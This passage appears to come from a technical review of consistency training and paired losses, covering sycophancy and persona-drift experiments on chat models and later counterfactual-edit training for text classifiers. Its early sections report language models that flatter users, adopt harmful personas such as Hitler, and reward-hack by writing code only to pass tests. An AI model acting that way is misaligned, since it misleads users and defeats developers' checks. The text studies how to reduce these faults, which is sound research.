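In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues added the cue with wrongly answered examples to the training set. The two methods again reduced switching on the untrained cues by comparable amounts, and answer matching again suppressed mentions much more.

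### A re-test on five models

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared answer and activation matching with two new objectives. One matches the activations inside the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and the other matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They trained five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 sycophancy prompts and measured how much of the cue's effect remained.

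On held-out questions, 78% of the effect remained after answer matching, 19% after feed-forward matching, 4% after activation matching and 2% after attention matching. On MMLU, the figures were 95%, 10%, 3% and 8.5%. This contradicts Irpan and colleagues, who found answer and activation matching about equally good. Different training settings may explain part of the gap. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and Chua and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, so answer matching may have had too little training here.

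Near-perfect scores on these cues did not carry over to a different sycophancy test, in which users describe themselves and ask for the model's opinion. Models without consistency training agreed with the user 90% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. This rate was 80% after activation matching and 84% after both new objectives.

### Persona drift

The same pairing can protect a model's identity. A chat model may start to answer as a particular person if the prompt contains enough harmless biographical facts about them. Gautam and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 pairs. The cued prompt put facts about Hitler before a question, and the target was the model's own response to the question alone. They tested on 44 personas, 24 harmful and 20 benign, with 32 facts in the prompt. A judge model decided whether the answers claimed the persona's identity and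 rated their values from 0 to 100.

| Training | Adopts a harmful persona (%) | Values, harmful personas | Values, benign personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 11 | 90 |
| Answer matching | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Activation matching | 39 | 69 | 96 |
| Feed-forward matching | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Attention matching | 49 | 49 | 98 |

Answer matching worked on all 43 personas that were not in training, and worked equally well when the training facts were about Gandhi. The model therefore learned to keep its own identity in general, not just to reject one person. However, the test is less demanding than it looks because its four questions were among the 19 used to build the training pairs.

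Another experiment shows how narrow such training can be. Some Gemma models produce distressed replies when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. Gautam and colleagues used the rejected conversations as cued prompts and calm answers to the original question as targets. After 20 rejections in conversations based on ordinary user requests, 62.4% of the untrained model's replies showed high distress, compared with none after answer matching and 89.6% after activation matching. Activation matching has nothing to match the rejected turns against, because the clean prompt contains only the question.

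The calmer model was not generally more robust. Its average score for values rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when Gautam and colleagues placed biographical facts before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they placed the same facts after it. They suggest that a model trained to respond calmly to pushback also learns to cooperate with requests to play a role.

Their paper contradicts itself about another side effect. The main text reports that this training raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.49 to 0.87. The appendix gives the same two numbers as the rate at which the model refused such requests, which would mean the training made it safer. The experiment cannot count as evidence for either claim until someone resolves the discrepancy.

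### When the clean answer is already bad

All of these objectives copy behaviour from the clean prompt to the cued one, so they could also spread bad behaviour. Irpan and colleagues noted the risk and kept only prompts on which the model already behaved well. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without that safeguard by giving models one of four faults before consistency training.

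The sycophantic model was fine-tuned on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. It then confirmed wrong answers too. Reward-hacking models learned to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, for example with code written only to pass the tests. Other models learned to give risky financial advice and became harmful on unrelated questions, a side effect called emergent misalignment. The last group learned a spurious correlation between mentions of "ambiance" and positive ratings in restaurant reviews.

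The table shows the average change in the fault's frequency, in percentage points, and, in brackets, the share of 20 runs in which the fault became less frequent.

| Fault | Activation matching | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| Spurious feature | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |

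Consistency training increased sycophancy but made the two other kinds of misbehaviour much rarer. The increase in sycophancy is statistically significant for activation matching but not for answer matching, and neither result for the spurious feature is significant. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts, such as the simple strategy of agreeing with the user, and weakens behaviour that varies, such as reward hacks, which differ from task to task.

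They attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained normal chat models, whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic, whereas these models were already sycophantic. But this explanation fits their own example poorly. Its clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without proposing an answer, so the model's answer may be wrong but cannot be sycophantic.

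The side effects on ability make all eight results hard to interpret. According to an appendix, the models averaged 28.2% on MMLU after activation matching and 25.7% after answer matching, where guessing would give 25%. A model that has lost most of its ability will also stop writing clever reward hacks, so the large reductions may not reflect better behavior. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse. Africa and Mani also used a variant of answer matching that compares word probabilities for the two prompts at the positions they share at the end, instead of training on a sampled answer.

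Africa and Mani also tested five methods that do not use paired prompts, such as training a model on whichever of its own answers it assigns the highest probability. These raised sycophancy by 4.2 points on average, but the effect depended heavily on the starting model. Sycophancy rose 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training as an assistant, and barely changed in the instruction-tuned version (−0.2). Training on the model's single most probable answer, with no selection, changed sycophancy by −0.7 points. The risk is therefore probably greatest when developers apply consistency training before teaching a model to behave as an assistant.

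Gautam and colleagues studied badly trained models that still gave good answers without the cue, so those answers could serve as training targets. When developers fine-tune a model on harmful advice, they can add a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that describes the harm. The model then misbehaves mainly when that prompt is present. In three such models, the share of misaligned answers was near zero without the prompt and between 28.9% and 40.4% with it. Gautam and colleagues treated the system prompt as the cue and ran answer matching on fewer than 200 pairs, using the model's answers without the prompt as targets. The misaligned answers almost disappeared, even when the prompt was present. Further training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced them only partly, so most of the improvement came from pairing the harmful prompt with the model's own harmless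 answers.

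## How much of the robustness gain comes from the pairing

Most experiments with paired losses change several things at once. To isolate the effect of the pairing, an experiment needs to train on the same texts in four ways: with shuffled or paired batches, each with and without the added loss.

The comparison also needs several runs of each version, because accuracy on a new dataset often varies by a point or more between random seeds. Researchers have to choose settings without using the test data. Teney and colleagues complain that most researchers using one visual question-answering benchmark pick models by their test scores. A model that gives the same answer to all of the benchmark's yes-or-no questions can score above 62%, so this practice may select a lucky run or a faulty program.

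For classifiers, the PairCFR ablation by Qiu and colleagues comes closest to this design. They trained ten models per version for sentiment and seven for natural language inference, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The difference in results between shuffled and paired batches measures the effect of the pairing.

### PairCFR with and without paired batches

The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy, averaged over four test sets for sentiment and five for inference. Every model in it was trained on the same human edits.

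| Model and task | Shuffled, cross-entropy | Paired, cross-entropy | Shuffled, contrastive loss added | Paired, contrastive loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 86.34 | 86.63 | 87.16 | 87.66 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.65 | 87.84 | 89.07 | 89.87 |
| Sentence-BERT, sentiment | 85.14 | 85.30 | 85.49 | 85.93 |
| T5, sentiment | 88.12 | 88.71 | 88.77 | 89.58 |
| BERT, inference | 52.69 | 53.52 | 54.15 | 55.59 |
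| RoBERTa, inference | 63.82 | 65.96 | 65.34 | 66.78 |
| Sentence-BERT, inference | 51.57 | 51.90 | 52.39 | 53.27 |
| T5, inference | 63.74 | 63.20 | 64.10 | 64.98 |

These averages come from the individual test-set scores because some published averages disagree with those scores. For RoBERTa on sentiment, Qiu and colleagues report 89.87 for the full method in their main comparison and 89.61 in the ablation, and the individual scores average 89.87. For T5 on Twitter, the table uses the ablation's 87.03 because the main comparison's figure, 87.90 ± 0.45, is identical to RoBERTa's and may be a copying error.

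On sentiment, BERT scored 85.4% when trained on an equal number of unedited reviews, and the full method raised this by 2.2 points. Replacing the unedited reviews with originals and edits accounted for 0.9 points. The other 1.3 came from pairing and the contrastive loss, and the split between them depends on which is added first. Paired batches added 0.3 points with cross-entropy alone and 0.5 when the contrastive loss was also used. The contrastive loss added 0.8 points in shuffled batches and 1.0 in paired ones. Averaging the two orders gives 0.4 points for pairing and 0.9 for the loss, so pairing accounts for slightly less than a fifth of the total gain.

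Across all eight rows, paired batches alone added 0.5 points on average, the contrastive loss alone added 0.9, and the two together added 1.8. The combined gain is 0.4 points more than the sum of the separate gains, which is consistent with the contrastive loss making some use of the edit in the same batch.

The averages combine results that differ widely between models. On inference, paired batches alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the contrastive loss alone. Paired batches alone lowered T5's accuracy by 0.5 points, with significant falls on both halves of MNLI and on the spelling test. T5 gained from paired batches only when they were combined with the contrastive loss.

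RoBERTa's gain from paired batches comes almost entirely from the negation test, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.4%. The average gain on the other four test sets was 0.5 points. Most of the negation gain reversed a drop caused by training on the edits, since RoBERTa scored 52.5% after training on unedited text. Pooled training on edits also lowered negation accuracy by 5.5 points for BERT and 10.2 points for Sentence-BERT. The full method recovered only 3.8 and 2.2 of those points, so pairing did not reliably reverse the drop.

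### Gains and run-to-run variation

Many of these differences are about the same size as the variation between runs. If accuracy on a test set has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a gain has to reach roughly 0.9 points to be distinguishable from noise. BERT's gains from paired batches alone ranged from 0.03 to 0.9 points on the four sentiment sets, with standard deviations of up to 2.7, and none was significant.

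Qiu and colleagues ran paired t-tests on each step of the ablation for each model and test set. The table shows how many of the 36 out-of-distribution comparisons for each step changed significantly.

| Step | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the batches, cross-entropy alone | 9 | 4 |
| Pair the batches, contrastive loss present | 21 | 0 |
| Add the contrastive loss, shuffled batches | 14 | 1 |
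| Add the contrastive loss, paired batches | 26 | 0 |

About two of 36 tests would reach the 5% significance level by chance. The counts for T5 on sentiment are also doubtful, because the published p-values for two different steps agree in four of five places. Even so, paired batches with the contrastive loss have a small but real effect, while paired batches alone have no dependable effect.

Paired batching seems to make training on inference steadier. With cross-entropy alone, it lowered the standard deviation in 18 of 20 inference comparisons, but in only 7 of 16 sentiment comparisons. This fits the earlier example in which the effects of an original and its edit on the weight of "horror" cancel out within one training step.

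Two features of the design could inflate the effects. Qiu and colleagues tuned the loss weight and temperature for the full method and list one setting per model and task. If the shuffled version used the same setting, the comparison slightly favours paired batches. On natural language inference, most of BERT's 2.1-point gain from the contrastive loss in paired batches comes from removing neutral examples from that loss.

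### Contrastive training on unedited text

A contrastive loss can also help without any edits. As one baseline, Qiu and colleagues used back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) to make rewordings with the same label, then trained on the originals and rewordings with a supervised contrastive loss. They kept the amount of training text the same as for the other methods. The table compares this baseline with the other training methods for BERT and its two relatives.

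| Model and task | Unedited, cross-entropy | Unedited, contrastive loss | Edits, pooled training | Edits, full PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 85.42 | 85.75 | 86.34 | 87.66 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.14 | 89.27 | 87.65 | 89.87 |
| Sentence-BERT, sentiment | 84.09 | 84.88 | 85.14 | 85.93 |
| BERT, inference | 52.41 | 52.44 | 52.69 | 55.59 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 64.65 | 65.93 | 63.82 | 66.78 |
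| Sentence-BERT, inference | 50.90 | 51.64 | 51.57 | 53.27 |

For RoBERTa on sentiment, contrastive training on unedited text produced 2.1 of the 2.7 points that the full method gained over ordinary training, so the edits and the pairing together added only 0.6. On Yelp, the unedited version was significantly better than the full method, at 94.7% against 93.4%. Both kinds of contrastive training beat pooled training on edits by more than 1.5 points. The pattern reverses for BERT, where the contrastive loss on unedited text gained 0.3 points on sentiment and nothing on inference.

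A second baseline that uses no edited examples gives RoBERTa much the same result. It picks hard examples from the original training set, pushes the misleading ones away with a contrastive loss, and reaches 89.5% on sentiment.

Bae and colleagues also tested contrastive training without edited texts as a baseline, using the larger version of RoBERTa. It raised average out-of-distribution accuracy on sentiment from 85.6% to 87.9%, but lowered it on inference from 73.6% to 64.5%. Another baseline randomly swapped in synonyms or inserted, moved and deleted words in reviews, keeping the original labels. It reached 90.4% on sentiment, compared with 88.9% for pooled training on human edits. Much of the sentiment gain therefore requires neither label-flipping edits nor pairs, at least for RoBERTa. On inference, both baselines did worse than ordinary training on the originals, so a contrastive loss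 is not a general substitute for edits.

### Randomly matched pairs

Another control keeps the texts and the loss but pairs the texts at random. Teney and colleagues used this control for gradient supervision, which aligns the model's input gradient with the edit. If the loss helps only by constraining the gradient, random pairs should work about as well as true ones.

They also ran this control on COCO, a collection of photographs, where the classifier has to list the objects in each one. A program makes the edited version of a photograph by painting out one object. The "hard" photographs contain combinations of objects that never occur in training. The COCO figures are mean average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks the objects that are present above those that are not. The other figures are accuracy.

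| Test set | Pooled training | Gradient loss, true pairs | Gradient loss, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb originals | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| IMDb edits | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| SNLI originals | 39.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| SNLI edits | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| MNLI | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |
| COCO, edited | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| COCO, hard edited | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |

On IMDb, random pairs reduced the classifier to guessing. Teney and colleagues take this as confirmation that the true relations between texts carry the signal. The result shows that the loss responds to the pairing, but it is weak evidence of how much the pairing adds, because they had set the weight of the gradient loss to 20 for this task. If random targets are roughly at right angles to the gradient, the gradient loss is about 1 and contributes about 20 to the total. The cross-entropy of a model that guesses is only 0.69,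 so the random targets outweigh the labels. A fairer control would choose a new weight for the random pairs, and a weight near zero would bring accuracy back to that of pooled training. The value of the true pairs is then their lead over pooled training, which was 2.5 points on edited reviews, compared with the 33 points the edits had already added.

On inference, where the weight was 0.01, random pairs did not cause this damage. They raised accuracy on MNLI by 3.3 points over pooled training, three quarters of the 4.4 points gained with true pairs. This brought the model back to about the 46.0% it reached without edits. On SNLI itself, random pairs produced only about a quarter of the gain from true pairs. So most of the improvement on MNLI, the only out-of-distribution test for this task, did not depend on correct pairing.

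Chance may explain part of that result. With a weight of 0.01, the gradient term can add at most 0.02 to the total loss, which is small for a three-point gain. Teney and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs. The test set of original SNLI examples has only 400 items, so a 1.3-point gain there is about five more correct answers.

The clearest evidence comes from COCO, where random pairs returned the classifier to the level of pooled training on both sets of edited photographs, so the whole gain of 1.2 to 1.7 points depended on true pairs. For chat models, the clean-copy control of Imran and colleagues similarly showed that the drop in mentions of the cue came from the pairing and not from fine-tuning alone.

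### Paired losses in question answering

Outside classification, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, separated the effect of edited questions from that of a paired loss. Their rules turn a question into its opposite. For example, the question whether the sun would appear larger from Mercury or from Earth becomes a question about where it would appear smaller, and the answer changes from Mercury to Earth. They also join two questions about cause and effect into a third. They trained RoBERTa on the original questions, then on a pool of original and generated questions, and finally on the same pool with a penalty on each pair:

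$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = \big|\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a' \mid q')\big|$$

Here $q'$ is the opposite question and $a'$ its correct answer. The penalty is zero when the model gives both correct answers the same probability. If it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is 1.10. Asai and Hajishirzi trained for some epochs before switching the penalty on, to avoid enforcing agreement between poor early guesses.

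The table shows results on WIQA (questions about causes and effects in described processes), QuaRel (qualitative comparison questions), and the comparison questions in HotpotQA. The first two rows give test accuracy, and the third gives F1 on the development set. The last three rows give development set scores after training on a fifth of the data.

| Dataset | Original questions | Generated questions added | Penalty also added |
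|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| QuaRel | 80.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| WIQA, 20% of data | 61.1 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| QuaRel, 20% of data | 56.4 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| HotpotQA, 20% of data | 71.0 | 73.1 | 71.9 |

The generated questions brought nearly all the improvement. On QuaRel, they added 4.7 points and the penalty added another 0.3. On HotpotQA, the penalty lowered the score. The penalty helped more when data were scarce, but it still added less than two points, compared with 11 to 13 from the generated questions. It reduced contradictory answers on QuaRel from 13.3% to 10.3%, but on HotpotQA they rose from 6.3% to 7.2%.

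One run by Asai and Hajishirzi comes closer to isolating the effect of the paired loss. WIQA already contains some linked questions, so they could apply the penalty without adding any text, and development accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.8%. Adding paraphrased questions without opposites raised accuracy only to 75.2%.

The form of the loss matters too. On ROPES, the contrastive loss of Dua and colleagues raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while unlikelihood training raised it by only 2.6. Asai and Hajishirzi's penalty produced small gains, but they used a different model and different datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive. One plausible reason for the difference is that their penalty constrains only the gap between the two correct answers' probabilities, so it is zero even when the model gives both answers a probability of 0.1.

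### Pairs inside the prompt

A recent experiment uses pairs in the training examples without changing the loss. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to decide whether a response meets a criterion, such as containing no made-up facts. For each labelled response, another model wrote a counterpart with the opposite label, and a third model checked it. The judge then trained both on judging a single response and on picking which of two responses meets the criterion. After training, it judges only single responses.

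Averaged over six criteria, the judge's macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) was 87.9 after training on single responses, 75.9 after training on pairs and 90.4 after training on both. Training two judges separately and averaging their parameters gave 86.6. Training on both beat training on single responses on every criterion, by 1.0 to 4.7 points.

Their explanation is based on how sharply each loss rises around its minimum. In joint training, each task pulls the parameters towards its own best values, most strongly in the directions where its loss is steepest. Averaging two finished models instead moves every parameter by the same fraction, even where one task provides no information. Pairs built from the same items should add information only about the feature that decides the label, without interfering with the single-response task.

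The main comparison doesn't directly test how much of the 2.5-point gain comes from the pairing, because it has no run that adds the generated responses as ordinary single items. The gain could come from the extra edited text, the pairing or both. The reported variation covers ten rounds of judging by each trained model, so it leaves out variation between training runs, which matters most here.

### Pair consistency and what accuracy allows

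Accuracy on single texts can miss an effect of pairing, since a paired loss aims to make a model get both members of a pair right. Pair consistency measures this, but it also rises with accuracy. For a test set of $n$ pairs, an accuracy of $a$ leaves $2n(1-a)$ errors, and each error spoils at most one pair. At least $n(2a-1)$ pairs therefore survive. At the other extreme, the $2na$ correct answers can fill at most $na$ pairs, so the consistency $c$ has to satisfy

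$$\max(0,\ 2a-1) \le c \le a$$

Gardner and colleagues' BERT averaged 89.0% on IMDb originals and edits, so its consistency, the share of pairs with both texts classified correctly, could be between 78.0% and 89.0%. The measured consistency was 77.8%, and rounding or slightly different samples could explain why it is 0.2 points below the minimum. Almost every error was in a separate pair, and BERT typically classified the original correctly and the edit wrongly.

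The limits also change how the results of Dua and colleagues look. On ROPES, their question-conditional contrastive loss raised both accuracy and consistency, but the higher accuracy lifted the lowest possible consistency from 31.4% to 53.2%. Relative to the range of possible values, consistency fell from 60% of the way between the lowest and highest under ordinary training to 49% under the contrastive loss.

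Johnson and Marasović propose a measure that takes account of how likely each value is. Suppose a model answers $A$ of the $2n$ texts correctly and every placement of those correct answers is equally likely. The probability that exactly $C$ pairs are fully correct is

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{\binom{n}{C}\binom{n-C}{A-2C}\,2^{A-2C}}{\binom{2n}{A}}$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, and the second counts the ways to choose the half-correct ones. The power of two accounts for which member of each half-correct pair is right. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for all values up to the observed one.

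For example, eight correct answers can be distributed across five pairs in 45 ways. Three pairs are fully correct in 40 of these, and four pairs are fully correct in the other five. A model with three fully correct pairs has a relative consistency of 89%, and a model with four has 100%.

A model can improve on both accuracy and consistency and still score lower on relative consistency. Johnson and Marasović compare two hypothetical models on 100 pairs. One has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, which gives a relative consistency of 93.0%. The other has 75% and 55%, which gives 37.1%. The second is the better model to use, but its correct answers fall into pairs slightly less often than they would by chance. Models with similar consistency can also differ widely in relative consistency. In Gardner and colleagues' tests, a parser that analyses sentence structure and a reading-comprehension model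 had consistencies of 17.3% and 17.6%. Their accuracies were 55.3% and 40.1%, so their relative consistencies were about 0% and 97.8%.

On ROPES, the model given ordinary training already scored 100%, the measure's maximum. If correct answers were placed at random, the standard deviation of consistency would be about $a(1-a)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.8 points for this model on the 844 ROPES pairs. Its actual consistency was about 11 standard deviations above chance. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their calculation treats all items as equally difficult. In practice, two questions about an easy passage are both easy, which raises consistency above chance even if the loss does nothing to encourage it.

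In their own experiments on CondaQA, a dataset about negation, the pairing may have made more of a difference. When the edit removed the negation, adding the contrastive loss to the larger model raised relative consistency from 88.7% to 98.6%, so consistency improved by more than the higher accuracy would predict. When the edit changed what the negation applied to, consistency rose by 2.6 points but relative consistency fell from 80.8% to 79.3%, so higher accuracy explains that gain. For the smaller model, relative consistency on the removed negations rose from 10.1% to 26.6% with the contrastive loss alone and rose less with the ordinary loss included, staying below chance in both cases. The published percentages fit a test set of 196 pairs, so even the larger model's gain on removed negations would amount to only six pairs.

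## What happens when the edited pairs are generated and noisy

Human edits are expensive and contain some errors. A language model can write thousands of edits for much less, but more of them may be wrong. Pooled training uses only the label of a generated text, whereas a paired loss also uses its relation to the original, so a faulty edit can do more harm under a paired loss.

### Three faults in generated pairs

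An edit meant to flip the label may fail to do so. *C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a generated review, "this movie is noisy", which a classifier wrongly labels positive. If the original review was also negative, the pair has opposite labels but the same sentiment. Other edits produce garbled text. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to reverse a review that warned people off a film unless they enjoyed "low class torture". Most of the review became praise, but its advice became "watch it unless you don't like such a high class torture".

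An edit meant to keep the label may change it by accident. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, point out that changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" removes the praise. Many methods would still give the edited sentence the original label.

An edit may also have the right label but change more than it needs to. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SNLI. The premise describes a woman talking on a cellphone in front of railings by the ocean, and the neutral hypothesis says she is telling her boyfriend about plans for the night. The paper's program turned the hypothesis into a contradiction by moving the caller to a new car, which would have been enough, but it also changed the woman to a man in both sentences and removed the plans.

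### What each fault does to each loss

The effects in this table follow from the formulas of the losses and are not experimental results.

| Fault | Pooled cross-entropy | Gradient supervision | Contrastive loss | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flip failed | Pushes both texts towards a probability of one half | Aligns the gradient with incidental words | Separates two texts with the same meaning | Does not apply to flips |
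| The label flipped by accident | Teaches one wrong label | Does not apply to label-preserving edits | Draws together texts with different labels, if the edit serves as a positive | Weakens a causal feature |
| The edit changed too much | Does little harm, since the label is right | Rewards weight on the extra words | Lets the model separate the pair by the extra words | Does little harm if the label still holds |

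The losses differ most clearly on a failed flip, an edit that was meant to reverse the sentiment but didn't. Suppose the original and its edit are both positive, but the edit is labelled "negative". The texts are nearly the same, so a classifier gives both about the same probability $p$ of being positive. Their combined cross-entropy loss is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 1/2$, so the pair makes the classifier less certain about both texts. This effect is limited because the gradient with respect to their shared logit is $2p - 1$, which never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Correctly labelled reviews with similar words can outweigh the pair.

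In a contrastive loss, the weight of each negative is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its similarity to the anchor and $\tau$ the temperature. If the failed flip has a similarity of 0.95 and an ordinary negative 0.5, the ratio of their weights at a temperature of 0.1 is

$$\frac{e^{0.95/0.1}}{e^{0.5/0.1}} = e^{4.5} \approx 90$$

The ratio is about 4.5 at a temperature of 0.3 and about 620 at 0.07, the temperature Qiu and colleagues chose for RoBERTa and T5 on sentiment. In a batch with seven ordinary negatives, the failed flip receives 93% of the push at a temperature of 0.1 and 39% at 0.3. The model can reduce this loss only by using words that have no bearing on sentiment to separate the two texts. The closeness to the original that makes a correct edit a useful negative also makes a failed flip a harmful one.

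An edit that changes too much causes the most trouble for gradient supervision. In the earlier example, one number stands for a review's wording and another for its genre. A clean edit goes from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), but an edit that also turns a romance into a horror film goes to (−1, −1), which makes the target (2, 2). A classifier with weights (1, 1), which uses genre, then has a gradient loss of zero, while one with weights (1, 0), which ignores genre, has a loss of 0.29, so the loss favours relying on genre when it is meant to discourage it.

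For a consistency penalty, the main danger is an edit that accidentally flips the label. Suppose a classifier correctly gives "This movie is great" a logit of 3 and "This movie is supposed to be great" a logit of −3. A penalty on the squared gap pushes each logit towards the other with a gradient of 12 times the penalty weight. Pooled training, which mislabels the second sentence as positive, pushes its logit up with a gradient of only 0.95. The squared penalty's gradient grows with the gap, so it is largest when the classifier separates the two sentences best.

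### Edits that change the label in linear regression

Yang and colleagues extended their comparison of pooled training and consistency penalties to edits that change the correct label. The infinite penalty of the earlier version is wrong once edits change the label, because even the true weight vector $\theta^*$ gives some edits a different prediction from their originals. The penalty must therefore have a finite weight $\lambda$:

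$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{(1+\alpha)N}\|(\tilde X - MX)\theta\|^2$$

Here $X$ contains the $N$ originals and $y$ their labels. $\tilde X$ contains the originals and their $\alpha$ edits each, and $MX$ repeats the originals to the same length, so $\tilde X - MX$ records what the edits changed. The amount of label error is

$$C^2 = \frac{1}{(1+\alpha)N}\|(\tilde X - MX)\theta^*\|^2,$$

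the average squared change in the noise-free label. With the best $\lambda$, the expected excess risk is at most

$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{C K}{\sqrt N}$$

where $K$ depends on the label noise and on how large the inputs are relative to the edits. When $C$ is zero, this is the earlier result for clean edits. Both terms shrink as the data grow. Pooled training has an error that remains however much data there is, because it fits the edits to labels that are wrong for them.

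Pooled training and a consistency penalty can be compared in an example with a single feature of variance 1 whose true weight is 1. Each input has one edit, which keeps the label but adds independent noise of variance 1 to the feature. With unlimited data, pooled least squares gives a weight of 2/3. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives $1/(1+\lambda/2)$, which is 0.95 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 2/3 at $\lambda = 1$, and approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows. In this example, pooled training is the same as a penalty with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. A tunable penalty is better because $\lambda$ can be lowered when the edits are unreliable.

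With limited data, some penalty is still worthwhile if most edits are harmless. Yang and colleagues simulated 50 inputs with 30 features, ten of which affected the label. The edits added noise to 24 features, including four of those ten. At the best penalty weight, $\lambda = 3.2$, training with the penalty had a lower excess risk than pooled training. That value is specific to the simulation, but the best weight should be neither zero nor infinite in other settings too.

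They also varied how strongly a program altered photographs from CIFAR-100. Applying more transformations in a row makes it more likely that the altered photograph no longer shows its original class. The table gives test accuracy with a penalty weight of 10.

| Transformations per copy | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 68.56 | 69.32 | 69.97 | 69.66 |
| Consistency penalty | 70.66 | 70.65 | 70.01 | 68.95 |

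The penalty went from a 2.1-point lead to a 0.7-point deficit. Yang and colleagues believe the penalty enforced agreement on pairs whose labels had changed. Their theory suggests a smaller weight for the noisier copies, but they kept it at 10 throughout, so a tuned penalty might have kept some of its lead. They did not count how many labels had changed.

None of the studies cited here varies the share of wrong pairs under a paired loss on text. The closest is a control in which Teney and colleagues matched texts at random, in effect making every pair wrong. This reduced the sentiment classifier to guessing but did not harm the inference classifier. Real generated data mix correct and wrong pairs. A simple, direct test would be to replace a known share of human flips with paraphrases that keep the old meaning but carry the new label, then compare pooled training with each paired loss.

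### Machine edits under pooled training and ECF

Noisy edits can still help pooled training if they are varied enough. Dixit and colleagues trained a retrieval model to search about 8 million review sentences for ones with the opposite sentiment to a given sentence. GPT-3 then edited the given sentence using words from the retrieved sentences. Its prompt contained four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave to crowdworkers. Dixit and colleagues call these edits noisy and human-written edits clean.

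A classifier trained on IMDb alone scored 84.6% on SST-2. Adding human edits raised this to 88.2%, GPT-3 edits made without the retrieved words to 88.4%, and edits made with them to 90.8%. On tweets, the classifier scored 75.8% with human edits and 78.1% with retrieval-guided edits. On reviews that people had edited, human edits did better, at 88.5% to 86.4%. For pooled training on sentiment, then, the variety of the edits helped more than their cleanliness, except when the test set came from the same kind of human editing.

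Edits from older programs did much worse. Fan and colleagues tested their method, ECF, on two sets of machine-edited reviews. ECF applies one constraint to the two groups of texts and another to each pair. Program A in the table used pretrained models to control its edits, and program B replaced causal words it found by statistical matching. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy, averaged over SST-2, Amazon and Yelp.

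| Model | No edits | A, pooled | A, ECF | B, pooled | B, ECF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 62.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 64.0 |
| BERT | 85.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 88.8 |

For RoBERTa, ECF gained 5.9 and 5.0 points over pooled training on the two sets of machine edits, compared with 1.4 on human edits. Pooled training on those machine edits had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 8.7 and 6.5 points, so even with ECF the model was less accurate than when trained without edits. ECF beat training without edits in only two of the six combinations. RoBERTa's largest gains were on SST-2, where ECF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 83.2% with one set and from 74.8% to 84.5% with the other, still below the 86.4% reached without edits.

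The form of ECF's pair constraint may explain the larger gains. It pulls together the parts of the two representations that are orthogonal to the label vectors, and it never pushes a pair apart. When an edit fails to flip the label, the constraint only makes two similar texts more similar, which is harmless. When an edit changes too much, the constraint trains the model to ignore the extra change. However, Fan and colleagues ran their ablation only on human edits, so the gain on machine edits could equally come from the constraint that does not use the pairs.

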